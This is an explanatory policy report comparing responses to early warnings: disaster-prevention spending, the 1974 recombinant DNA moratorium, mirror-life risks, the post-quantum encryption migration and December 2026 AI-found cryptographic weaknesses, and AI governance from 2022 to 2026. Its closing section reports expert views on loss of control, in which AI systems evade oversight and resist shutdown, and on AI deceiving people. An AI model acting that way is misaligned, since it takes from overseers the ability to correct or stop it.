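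The savings continue, but they shrink as flood defences wear out, and money saved later is worth less today. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6 per cent wear and 4 per cent interest a year, so each four-year term's savings are worth about 68 per cent of the previous term's. The total is $5.00 + $3.39 + $2.30 and so on, or about $15.

The figure is often repeated, but it is imprecise. The statistical uncertainty in the 0.105 alone allows for anything from about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project may be worth less if governments have already built the best ones. But even $3 would be a good return. The estimate covers floods, storms and similar disasters, so it does not directly apply to pandemics.

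When follow-up tests in the same study separated payments to individuals from other relief, such as grants to clear debris, only the payments won votes. This complicates the idea that voters like relief and dislike prevention. Voters seem to have rewarded cheques, which are easy to notice and to credit to the president. Impatience explains the results less well, because preparedness projects won no votes even when a president started and finished them within one term.

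Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that election results cannot show what voters want if voters don't know what the government has spent. They instead surveyed Americans in 2021 and 2023. Large majorities supported more spending on prevention, even when it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and were more willing to support hypothetical candidates who offered prevention. Many mentioned prevention before they were asked about it.

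People can support prevention in a survey without committing to anything, so Gilens and colleagues tried to address this by looking at real votes. They found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other ballot measures. However, a ballot measure brings prevention to every voter's attention, and an ordinary budget does not. Both sets of results can therefore be right, because people may favour prevention and still not reward a president for a flood defence they have never heard of.

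Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that voters wanted more spending on both preparedness and relief, but legislators were more willing to spend on relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the average respondent in that research wanted their state to spend about six times as much on each as it did.

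Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, tested whether people who have lived through a disaster value prevention more. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. Neither people whose households had suffered in a disaster nor people in counties with heavy recorded damage gave more to preparedness than others did. More patient people gave slightly more.

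Information had a clearer effect. Bechtel and Mannino told some respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. These respondents gave about $5 million more to preparedness than the roughly $44 million uninformed respondents gave. The effect is modest for such a dramatic example, and nobody checked whether it lasted. People probably already know that floods are dangerous, but the result does suggest that surviving one teaches them little about how much a dam would have saved.

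### When a disaster uses up the money

Galanis and colleagues argue that the worst disasters can delay the laws that would reduce future risk. In their model of laws to cut greenhouse gas emissions, a disaster makes voters more worried about the climate, which raises the political value of such a law. It also destroys property and obliges the government to rebuild, which leaves it with less money and attention to spare.

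Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values a clean-energy programme at 12 and the best alternative use of the same money at 10. A moderate storm raises the programme's value to 15, because voters are worried, and the alternative's to 13, because some roads need repair. The programme still goes ahead. A catastrophic storm raises the values to 18 and 25, so the government rebuilds instead, even though concern about the climate is higher than ever. In the model, rebuilding is more likely to displace the programme when damage is large relative to the economy and when politicians care little about the future. The shortfall in clean-energy spending can last for a decade, because the country remains poorer after the fear has faded.

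Galanis and colleagues illustrate the argument with a series of violent storms in western Europe in early 1990. Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had far more disasters that year than their historical average. Public concern about global warming rose across the region between 1989 and 1991, and rose most where damage was greatest. But from 1990 to 2000, the four countries had on average 0.3 fewer climate laws than twelve neighbours. According to the data, the four passed none until 1997.

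This is weak evidence, and Galanis and colleagues call it an illustration, not a definitive causal test. A difference of 0.3 laws per country is about one law across the four countries. The count also seems to miss important measures, since Denmark introduced one of the world's first carbon taxes in 1992. Finland and the Netherlands had introduced theirs in 1990, around the time of the storms, so they may have passed fewer laws afterwards partly because they had started early. The extra damage averaged only about 0.12 per cent of national income a year, which seems too little to have delayed legislation for seven years.

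The more cautious claim, that disasters do not reliably produce climate laws, has better support. One study found no significant relationship between disasters and such laws, and another found that mainstream European parties paid no more attention to the environment after extreme weather. In a comparison of 15 American cases, communities that changed policy after extreme weather mostly prepared for the next event and did little about emissions.

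Chernobyl strained the Soviet budget for years, but it did not delay the notification convention, which cost very little. The model applies better to expensive measures, such as laboratories and stockpiles after a pandemic that has left governments in debt. Galanis and colleagues recommend setting money aside before a disaster, so that rebuilding cannot use it all up. A government that did so would be spending on something few voters would notice, when nothing had gone wrong.

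## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: pausing before any harm

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments. In December 2024 an international group asked everyone not to build mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Nobody had been harmed before either appeal, and governments had little to do with them at first. But the danger in 1974 turned out to be much smaller than the scientists had feared, so that case also supports the view that early action is often wasted.

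### The letter of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. Certain enzymes cut DNA so that its ends stick to other pieces cut in the same way. A scientist can join a frog gene to a plasmid, put the plasmid into *E. coli*, and let the bacteria copy the gene as they multiply.

In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg shelved the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made it much easier to join genes. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and Berg led the committee it set up.

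In their letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter.

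The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would be lost. The risk was not yet a recognised one when they paused, because specialists did not agree that the mechanism would work outside a test tube.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first in the history of science and says that everyone observed it, despite many protests. Time's *DOOMSDAY* compares it to 1939, when physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Those physicists kept their results secret but continued their experiments, so the moratorium proposed in the 1974 letter went further. The claim that everyone complied is hard to accept, because the Soviet Union was secretly starting a programme in those years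 to use genetic engineering for weapons, including antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and nobody outside could check what its laboratories were doing.

### Asilomar and the guidelines

About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without new controls. The organisers instead proposed matching precautions to each experiment's estimated danger. Laboratories would use physical containment, ranging from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms, and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

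The two kinds of protection multiply each other. Suppose a flask holds 10 billion bacteria and an accident releases one in 10,000, or a million cells. If only one weakened cell in 100 million can survive outside, an accident of that size will leave a survivor about once in a hundred times. (The accident is invented, but the NIH later used a survival limit of one in 100 million for some experiments.)

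Nearly all the participants accepted the plan, and most research could resume under provisional rules. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter. They prohibited a few kinds of experiment, and they bound institutions that took NIH money but not private companies. An institution that violated them could lose its grants.

The moratorium lasted seven months, but the rules delayed some research much longer. Scientists first had to breed the weakened bacteria, and the NIH did not certify a suitable strain until late 1976. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard flew to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to clone the human insulin gene under the strict containment the rules required. Their material was contaminated, and they came home with the rat gene instead. Genentech, a new Californian company, avoided the strictest rules by building the human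 gene chemically, and it made human insulin in bacteria the same year.

Meanwhile, the evidence was becoming reassuring. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in gut bacteria concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not plausibly cause an epidemic. Mice exposed to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus rarely became infected. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary care.

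The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, which probably made agreement easier. They also left out most of the public. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the research go ahead with extra precautions.

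### Was the pause necessary?

Watson later called the moratorium a mistake because it held up research over dangers nobody had evidence for and encouraged politicians to regulate. Berg defended it in *Nature* in 2008, arguing that scientists had earned public trust by raising the problem themselves. He also argued that researchers should raise such problems early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

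Watson is right about the evidence, but nobody had it in 1974, and scientists did some of the later experiments in response to the letter's request. British officials, by contrast, waited decades for evidence on asbestos that hardly anyone was gathering. It is harder to say whether the pause saved science from worse laws. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and passed none, but scientists were lobbying against them by then, so Asilomar may not have been the reason.

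The fear of cancer-causing gut bacteria proved largely unfounded, but the concern about antibiotic resistance did not. The NIH still requires special approval before a scientist gives a microbe a resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if that resistance could make a disease harder to treat.

### How a mirror bacterium could cause harm

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution cannot produce one because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but scientists might be able to build one in a laboratory.

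Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. These molecules cannot spread because they do not reproduce. A mirror cell would be just as hard to break down, and it would multiply. *Regenesis*, a book by Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church, had proposed mirror life as a safe, self-contained system that would not affect other organisms, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. Church later signed the warning against mirror life.

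Adamala, Agashe and colleagues set out the warning in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024). A mirror bacterium would first need food, and it could not use many of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria use. But some nutrients are achiral, meaning they have no left- or right-handed form. *E. coli* grows well on these alone, so its mirror version should too. Achiral nutrients are present in soil, water and animal bodies, and scientists could also engineer the cell to consume ordinary glucose.

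Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. It recognises them largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, immune cells have trouble cutting mirror proteins into the fragments they need to start a full response, and mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. If the same is true of whole mirror cells, they could multiply in the blood and organs. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction for microbiologists, points out that such a bacterium would be extremely dangerous even without toxins, because its growth alone would be enough to cause harm.

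The same mismatch could protect a mirror bacterium outdoors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. People and animals could therefore be exposed to it repeatedly. Most antibiotics would fail against it, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Researchers might develop new ones, but nobody could use them to treat all the forests and fields where it might live.

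Adamala and colleagues do not trust built-in safeguards either, such as making the cell depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. Once a cell with such a safeguard existed, somebody could remove the safeguard fairly easily, or use the same method to make a cell without it.

### From a warning to recommendations

Scientists had discussed the danger of mirror life informally for decades. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, dates the first warning to 1992, yet nobody assessed the danger thoroughly until building a mirror cell began to look possible. The US National Science Foundation was still funding work towards that goal in 2019, when it gave two universities a total of nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*.

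The *Science* article had 38 authors in nine countries. Some had made creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal, and most had been sceptical of the risk at first. They recommended that nobody build mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to support such work. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. But they asked for no new limits on other research into mirror molecules or on most research into ordinary synthetic cells.

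A month later the British government's chief scientific adviser held a meeting of experts on the subject. Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed in June and September 2025, and Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations that September, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to define red lines well before anyone can build a mirror organism.

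These bodies can only advise. As of late 2026, no treaty or national law seems to specifically prohibit creating a mirror organism. The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is still preparing its recommendations. Its leaders include the president of the European Research Council, a large public funder, and the head of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Existing rules may not cover mirror life. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) finds that American oversight still rests largely on the NIH guidelines, which grew out of the 1976 version, and that current systems were not designed for problems such as mirror life. The guidelines' definition of synthetic DNA mentions modified molecules that can pair with natural DNA. Mirror DNA generally cannot, so it is unclear whether a mirror genome would meet the definition.

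### Doubts about the danger and about the limits

Some scientists think mirror life is too remote to worry about. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), the materials scientist Richard Robinson calls much of the discussion speculative, since nobody knows whether a mirror cell would be viable or stable outside controlled conditions. Another expert in the same article takes the threat "not at all" seriously, because nobody has come close to making such a cell. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) puts it perhaps ten to thirty years away. A long wait is a reason to spend little on defences now, but it would not make the organism any safer if someone eventually built it.

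Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports a more specific objection, based on new computer modelling that suggests natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. The disagreement is partly about whether a lack of food would hinder mirror bacteria more than a lack of natural enemies would help them.

Suppose the natural bacteria in a pond could double every day, but viruses and predators kill them as fast as they multiply, so their number stays level. A mirror bacterium that finds little suitable food might grow by only 20 per cent a day, but if nothing kills it, its numbers still double about every four days. It would die out, however, if natural bacteria took so much of the achiral food that mirror cells starved faster than they divided. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Even if natural bacteria outcompeted mirror bacteria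 in ponds and soil, a mirror bacterium could still be harmful inside a person, where the immune system normally keeps competitors out.

With recombinant DNA, scientists ran cautious experiments and relaxed the rules as results came in. That method worked, but it can't settle the question for mirror life. According to the notes of the British meeting, people won't understand many of the risks of mirror life "unless it comes into being". Adamala and colleagues suggest testing how immune cells react to mirror molecules, which researchers can do safely, but such tests can only partly predict what a living mirror cell would do.

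Other scientists accept the danger but disagree about where research should stop. The UK Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) calls for rules that distinguish mirror molecules from anything that can reproduce, so that the rules do not delay new drugs and materials. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins, and a mirror version could produce mirror proteins for medicine much more easily than chemists can. It would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. WHO notes that some scientists regard it as a red line. Drawing the line there seems sensible if chemists can make enough mirror protein without it, as WHO expects, but a company that needed large, complex proteins might reasonably disagree.

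### Why scientists could restrain themselves

Few people could do the work in either case. In 1974 the signatories knew most of the laboratories that could join genes, and several signatories were giving up their own experiments. A mirror bacterium would be much harder to make. James Smith, who runs a fund that organises discussions of the subject, told 80,000 Hours that people put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. That much would be difficult to raise without a government or a large foundation, so a funder's refusal could stop the project.

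Public funders could also put pressure on biologists, who risked losing the grants that paid for their laboratories if they ignored the NIH. By contrast, no agency could have made a pig farmer give up antibiotics by cancelling a grant.

Little money depended on the research at first. Stanford applied for a patent on the gene-joining method in November 1974, during the moratorium, but Genentech was not founded until 1976. The patent eventually earned about $255 million, so shareholders would have had a great deal to lose from the same request ten years later. Mirror molecules already attract commercial interest, but no product requires a living mirror cell. According to Nautilus, some researchers who had considered making one have stopped. They gave up a project without losing income, which may be why so few people have fought the recommendations.

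The 1974 letter also made it fairly clear what people should not do. It described two types of experiment in a paragraph each, and a biologist could easily tell whether a plan fell under either. A rule against building a mirror organism is equally clear, but it is harder to draw a line among the steps that lead up to one. *Advances and risks in mirror life research* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, 2026) describes a continuum from single molecules through mirror genomes and ribosomes to whole organisms. Scientists who want to keep a safe distance will have to stop somewhere along it, even though each further step may bring useful results.

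### How often are early warnings false?

The recombinant DNA case shows that sincere, well-informed scientists can raise an alarm that proves mostly unfounded. If this happens often, governments that respond to every credible warning will waste effort and lose useful technology. In the best-known attempt to count such cases, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner accepted only four of 88 alleged false alarms as genuine.

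The allegations came from other writers, some of them critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner rejected them because some of the dangers turned out to be real and others were still in doubt. In some cases nobody had regulated anything, and in others the critics had considered only one of several harms. Sometimes the measure had reduced one danger but increased another, which is a different kind of mistake.

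One of the four accepted cases dates from 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never happened. The vaccine gave roughly one in 100,000 of them a paralysing nerve disease. Another case was saccharin, an artificial sweetener that carried a cancer warning in the United States until 2000, although the tumours that prompted the warning came from a mechanism specific to rats. The other two were fears that irradiated food would harm consumers, and that a fungus that ruined much of the American maize crop in 1970 would do so again in 1971.

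The count shows that many claims that a precaution was unnecessary were wrong. It does not show that only 4 or 5 per cent of warnings are false, because the 88 cases were a list of complaints, not a sample of warnings. The review also leaves out warnings that governments did not act on, which makes warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings. Governments act on 40, of which 4 are unfounded, and ignore 60, of which 50 are unfounded. The review's definition would count only 4 false alarms, but a minister judging a new warning needs to know that 54 of the 100 were unfounded.

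Cox's objection about highly uncertain risks also has some force, because a baseless fear can stay "in doubt" for decades if nobody can prove that a substance never harms anyone. But when a precaution works, critics may later cite the lack of harm as proof that it was unnecessary.

*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the American biologist Paul Ehrlich, is a better example of a confident warning that failed. Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, and food production per person rose. He was right that the population was growing fast, but he badly underestimated the new varieties of wheat and rice that farmers in Asia were already planting. In 1980 he also bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become scarcer and more expensive over ten years. All five became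 cheaper after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.07.

This warning came from a credentialed scientist and had a plausible mechanism, but it was a forecast of how whole societies would behave, which is much harder to predict than what a virus does in a mouse. Many economists and agricultural scientists disagreed with it at the time. It would therefore not have qualified as a recognised risk, though an official in 1968 might have found that hard to judge.

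Fear of overpopulation also did harm. In 1976–77 India sterilised about eight million people, many under pressure or by force. The book was not solely responsible, since Indian officials had their own sterilisation targets and foreign lenders were urging them to slow population growth. But the harm to the people sterilised was permanent, whereas biologists who had waited for the Asilomar rules could resume their experiments.

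How much harm a false alarm does depends heavily on how people respond to it. If the sceptics are right about mirror life, a ban on building mirror organisms will do very little harm, because hardly anybody needs them. A ban on mirror ribosomes could delay useful medicines for years, so it ought to require stronger evidence.

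## Quantum-safe encryption: starting early because the change takes years

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at AT&T, showed that a quantum computer could break the kind of encryption that was about to secure the internet. Nobody had built a quantum computer then, and nobody has yet built one large enough to do this. The main American standards agency nevertheless began organising a replacement in 2016, when some specialists thought such a machine was a century away. If nobody ever builds one, critics may call the warning a false alarm. But the replacement became useful in December 2026 for a reason unrelated to quantum computers.

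### What a quantum computer would break

To communicate securely online, a customer and a bank first have to agree on a secret key, even though anyone may be listening. Public-key encryption makes this possible. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, the bank publishes a very large number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone can use the number to lock a message, but only someone who knows the primes can unlock it. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, but working back from 3,233 to the two primes takes much longer, and the numbers in real use have more than 600 digits. Elliptic-curve encryption relies on a different problem, the discrete logarithm, which is also easy in one direction and very hard in the other.

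Shor, in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, gave efficient methods for both problems. The method for factoring looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, and 2² is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, which are the factors of 15. (Some starting numbers don't work, and one then tries another.)

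With a 600-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to reach the point where it repeats. A quantum computer can process a combination of all the steps at once and make the wrong answers cancel out. *Shor's Quantum Factoring Algorithm*, a written lecture on the method, gives a formula in which doubling the number of digits only slightly more than quadruples the work, so longer keys would not help for long.

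Messages sent today are also at risk, because a spy can record them, including the exchange that set up the key, and read them once there is a quantum computer that can break the encryption. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Algorithms Standardization and Performance Analysis* (2022) dates the threat to 1994, since someone could later read any vulnerable message sent after that. This is true in principle, but few people recorded the traffic of the 1990s, and little of it still matters.

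Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, also rely on these mathematical problems. A future quantum computer could forge new signatures, but that would not let it read old messages, so replacing signatures is usually less urgent than replacing encryption.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca of the University of Waterloo in Canada, who also wrote *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), proposed a simple rule for deciding when to start. Let *X* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* the years needed to change the systems, and *Z* the years until someone can break the encryption. Action is already late if

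*X* + *Y* > *Z*

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to change its systems, and expects that in 15 years a quantum computer will be able to break its current encryption. Any record sent after year 5 must stay secret past year 15, so everything the hospital sends between years 5 and 8 will become readable too soon. A record sent in year 8, for example, must stay secret until year 18 but will become readable three years earlier. To avoid this, the hospital should have started three years ago, or it must now finish the change in five years.

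The rule means that a distant danger can require action now. A town that needs eight years to build a dyke can wait a while before preparing for a flood expected in fifteen. A hospital can't put off changing its encryption, because a quantum computer will be able to decrypt records that seemed safe when the hospital encrypted them.

Global Risk Institute's *A quantum of prevention for our cyber-security* points out that a company can remove malware or patch a software bug once it finds them, but a replacement for broken encryption generally takes years to develop. If *Y* alone is larger than *Z*, the system fails before its replacement is ready, even if none of the data has to stay secret for long.

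### When nobody knows the date

An organisation can usually estimate how long its data must stay secure and how long changing its encryption will take, but estimates of when a practical quantum computer will exist have varied widely. The security expert Bruce Schneier once put practical quantum computers 30 to 40 years away, then withdrew the prediction in August 2015 because the NSA was preparing for them sooner (*NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*). In a 2016 talk, the cryptographer Aumasson said he did not expect one within 100 years, though he noted that others expected one in under ten. *PMMP* (2023), a guide to managing the change, gave 2040 to 2050 as the prevailing expert assumption. Mosca had put the chance at one in two by 2031, according to *On the Formalization of Cryptographic Migration* (2024).

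Experts surveyed each year have come to expect a code-breaking quantum computer sooner. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) put the average chance of one within ten years at 19 per cent using the bottom of the ranges that experts chose, and 34 per cent using the top. In the next survey, which 26 experts answered, the figures were 28 and 49 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *Experts warn of potential quantum disruption to blockchain security*. Mosca runs a company that works on quantum-safe security, so he has an interest in making the threat seem urgent, but he had the same interest in earlier years, which makes it hard to attribute the increase to that.

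One response is to calculate the result for several dates. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a planning framework for company networks, uses 5, 10 and 15 years as scenarios, not predictions. The values of *X* and *Y* below are invented.

| Data | *X* + *Y* | Machine in 5 years | In 10 years | In 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 1 + 3 | 1 year to spare | 6 to spare | 11 to spare |
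| Product plans | 5 + 4 | 4 years late | 1 to spare | 6 to spare |
| Hospital records | 10 + 8 | 13 years late | 8 late | 3 late |
| Classified files | 25 + 8 | 28 years late | 23 late | 18 late |

The answer depends on the unknown date only for the product plans. The hospital and the intelligence agency are late in every scenario. The card company can wait in all of them, but only briefly in the first.

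For the cases in between, probability is a better guide than a date. *GAUGE* (2026) shows that the best policy is to change once the chance of the machine's arrival passes a certain threshold, and that Mosca's rule is the special case in which the date is certain. If changing early costs a firm an extra £1 million and exposure would cost it £10 million, the firm should change early when the chance of exposure is above 10 per cent. The experts' figures of 28 and 49 per cent are both above that threshold, so the firm does not need to know which is more accurate. If exposure would cost only £2.5 million, the threshold is 40 per cent, which lies between the two figures, and the right decision depends on which is closer to the truth.

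### From a call for methods to deadlines

The NSA announced in August 2015 that it planned to move to quantum-resistant methods. In 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that sets American civilian encryption standards, asked cryptographers around the world to propose some. It received dozens of candidates and invited everyone to attack them. In 2022 a researcher broke one of the finalists, Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop, and two other researchers broke a version of another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour. NIST had time to drop both. It published the first standards in August 2024, nearly eight years after the call, though Aumasson had expected at least ten.

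By the definition used for the other cases, the risk was recognised long before 2016, because hardly anyone disputed Shor's mathematics. The first binding measures came much later. In December 2022, a US law required federal agencies to list the vulnerable systems they would have to replace. An executive order of June 2026 gave agencies until 2035 to finish the change, but their most important systems must change how they set up keys by 2030 and how they handle signatures by 2031, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Britain wants its highest-priority systems changed by the end of 2030.

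*GAUGE* points out that any such deadline implies a judgement about how likely a code-breaking quantum computer is. A file sent on the last day of 2035 that must stay secret for 25 years is safe only if nobody can break the old encryption before the end of 2060. Taking that risk is reasonable for a card payment but unwise for an informant's name.

The work was easier to start than most of the precautions in the other cases. An organisation that changes its encryption protects its own data even if its rivals do nothing, provided the other end of each connection supports the new method, so it has little reason to free ride. No large industry stood to lose its product, and security companies stood to gain. Even so, the White House estimated in 2024 that the change would cost the federal government alone about $7.1 billion over ten years.

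Progress by 2026 was uneven. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already used post-quantum encryption, according to Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A few companies supply most browsers and web servers and could change the encryption through automatic updates. Digital signatures were further behind. A 2026 industry report found no browser that could check website certificates with the new signatures, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). Industrial and embedded equipment can stay in service for more than twenty years, and some of it will need new hardware.

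Cryptocurrencies face a different difficulty because no single authority can order their users to change. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) calculated that Bitcoin and Ethereum could finish the change by about 2031 if they started promptly, well before a quantum computer arrived in 2035. The main danger it found was that their communities might not agree to start until around 2033. The calculation assumed that only a quantum computer could break the encryption.

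### The discoveries of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American government networks to "immediately accelerate" the change to quantum-safe encryption. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. In a separate statement with two other agencies, it said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed faster migration the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

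Three days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) gave a few more details. While testing unreleased models, which by then were also solving famous open problems in mathematics, researchers at the two AI companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards. Both companies had planned to migrate their own systems several years later, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027 and said they would finish critical systems sooner.

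They did not name the affected methods or publish their own, so outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) offers some confirmation, quoting Whitehouse as saying that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said people need not worry about their bank accounts.

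The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery is probably an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. The guidance allows a large version of RSA as a stopgap, which fits his inference, but it does not state that anyone has broken the methods it directs operators to remove. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense of the word. Elliptic curves therefore seem the most likely target, though the public evidence is indirect.

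Mosca's rule still applies here, because he defined *Z* as the time until a quantum computer or any other advance breaks the encryption. If a hostile government could make the same discovery in two years, the hospital's exposure would grow from three years to sixteen.

### A replacement prepared for something else

NIST had its standards ready for a threat that nobody had designed them to meet. If it had waited until December 2026 to issue its call and taken just as long, the standards would have appeared in 2034. Hurrying would have risked choosing a method like SIKE, which failed only after nearly five years of scrutiny.

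This was only partly luck. The new methods rest on different mathematics from RSA and elliptic curves, so an attack on the old methods often won't work on the new ones, whether or not it uses a quantum computer. But the same AI models can also attack the new methods. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. On 30 November the company published a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind NIST's main new standards.

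In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of outside cryptographers examined the second result. Against the smallest version of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a quantum computer, which is completely impractical. The group expects improvements to the attack soon, but nobody knows whether they will ever matter in practice. It recommends continuing the change, because the old encryption is much easier to break, while making systems flexible enough to replace any one method quickly. It also wants NIST to standardise more methods based on different mathematics.

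That last recommendation looks particularly important if Valsorda is right. Browsers mostly use a hybrid that combines a lattice method with a 256-bit elliptic curve, so an attacker has to break both. If the curve is weak, the data's security depends almost entirely on the lattice method.

The case partly supports the idea that governments act only when a danger is close. The NSA and NIST started while most experts thought the danger was decades away, and most British web traffic had changed before the December announcements. But Whitehouse felt he had to stress that Britain's deadlines were not optional, because some people might think they were, and even the two AI companies had planned to take several more years. After the discoveries, NIST said it would soon publish a faster timetable. Organisations that had waited for proof that a quantum computer was coming now have to hurry, even though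 no such computer has arrived. Soghoian warns that a rushed change costs far more than a planned one and can take important systems out of service.

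## AI: what governments did and when, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, 28 countries had signed a declaration on the dangers of AI, and within two years the European Union had a binding law. This was faster than in most of the other cases. Yet the two American companies whose models exposed weak encryption in December 2026 still did not need a licence, at least on paper, to release new models in the United States.

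### How far AI is a recognised risk

Specialists agree about some dangers of AI much more than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, is the nearest thing to an official inquiry. Governments commissioned the series in 2023, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. According to a summary by Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, criminals and state-linked hackers already use general-purpose AI in their attacks. Loss of control, in which AI systems evade oversight and resist attempts to shut them down, is more disputed, and experts' views of its likelihood vary widely.

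*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, held in late 2025 over three anonymous rounds so that they could read one another's reasons and change their answers. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest average, 21.5 per cent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even with practical precautions.

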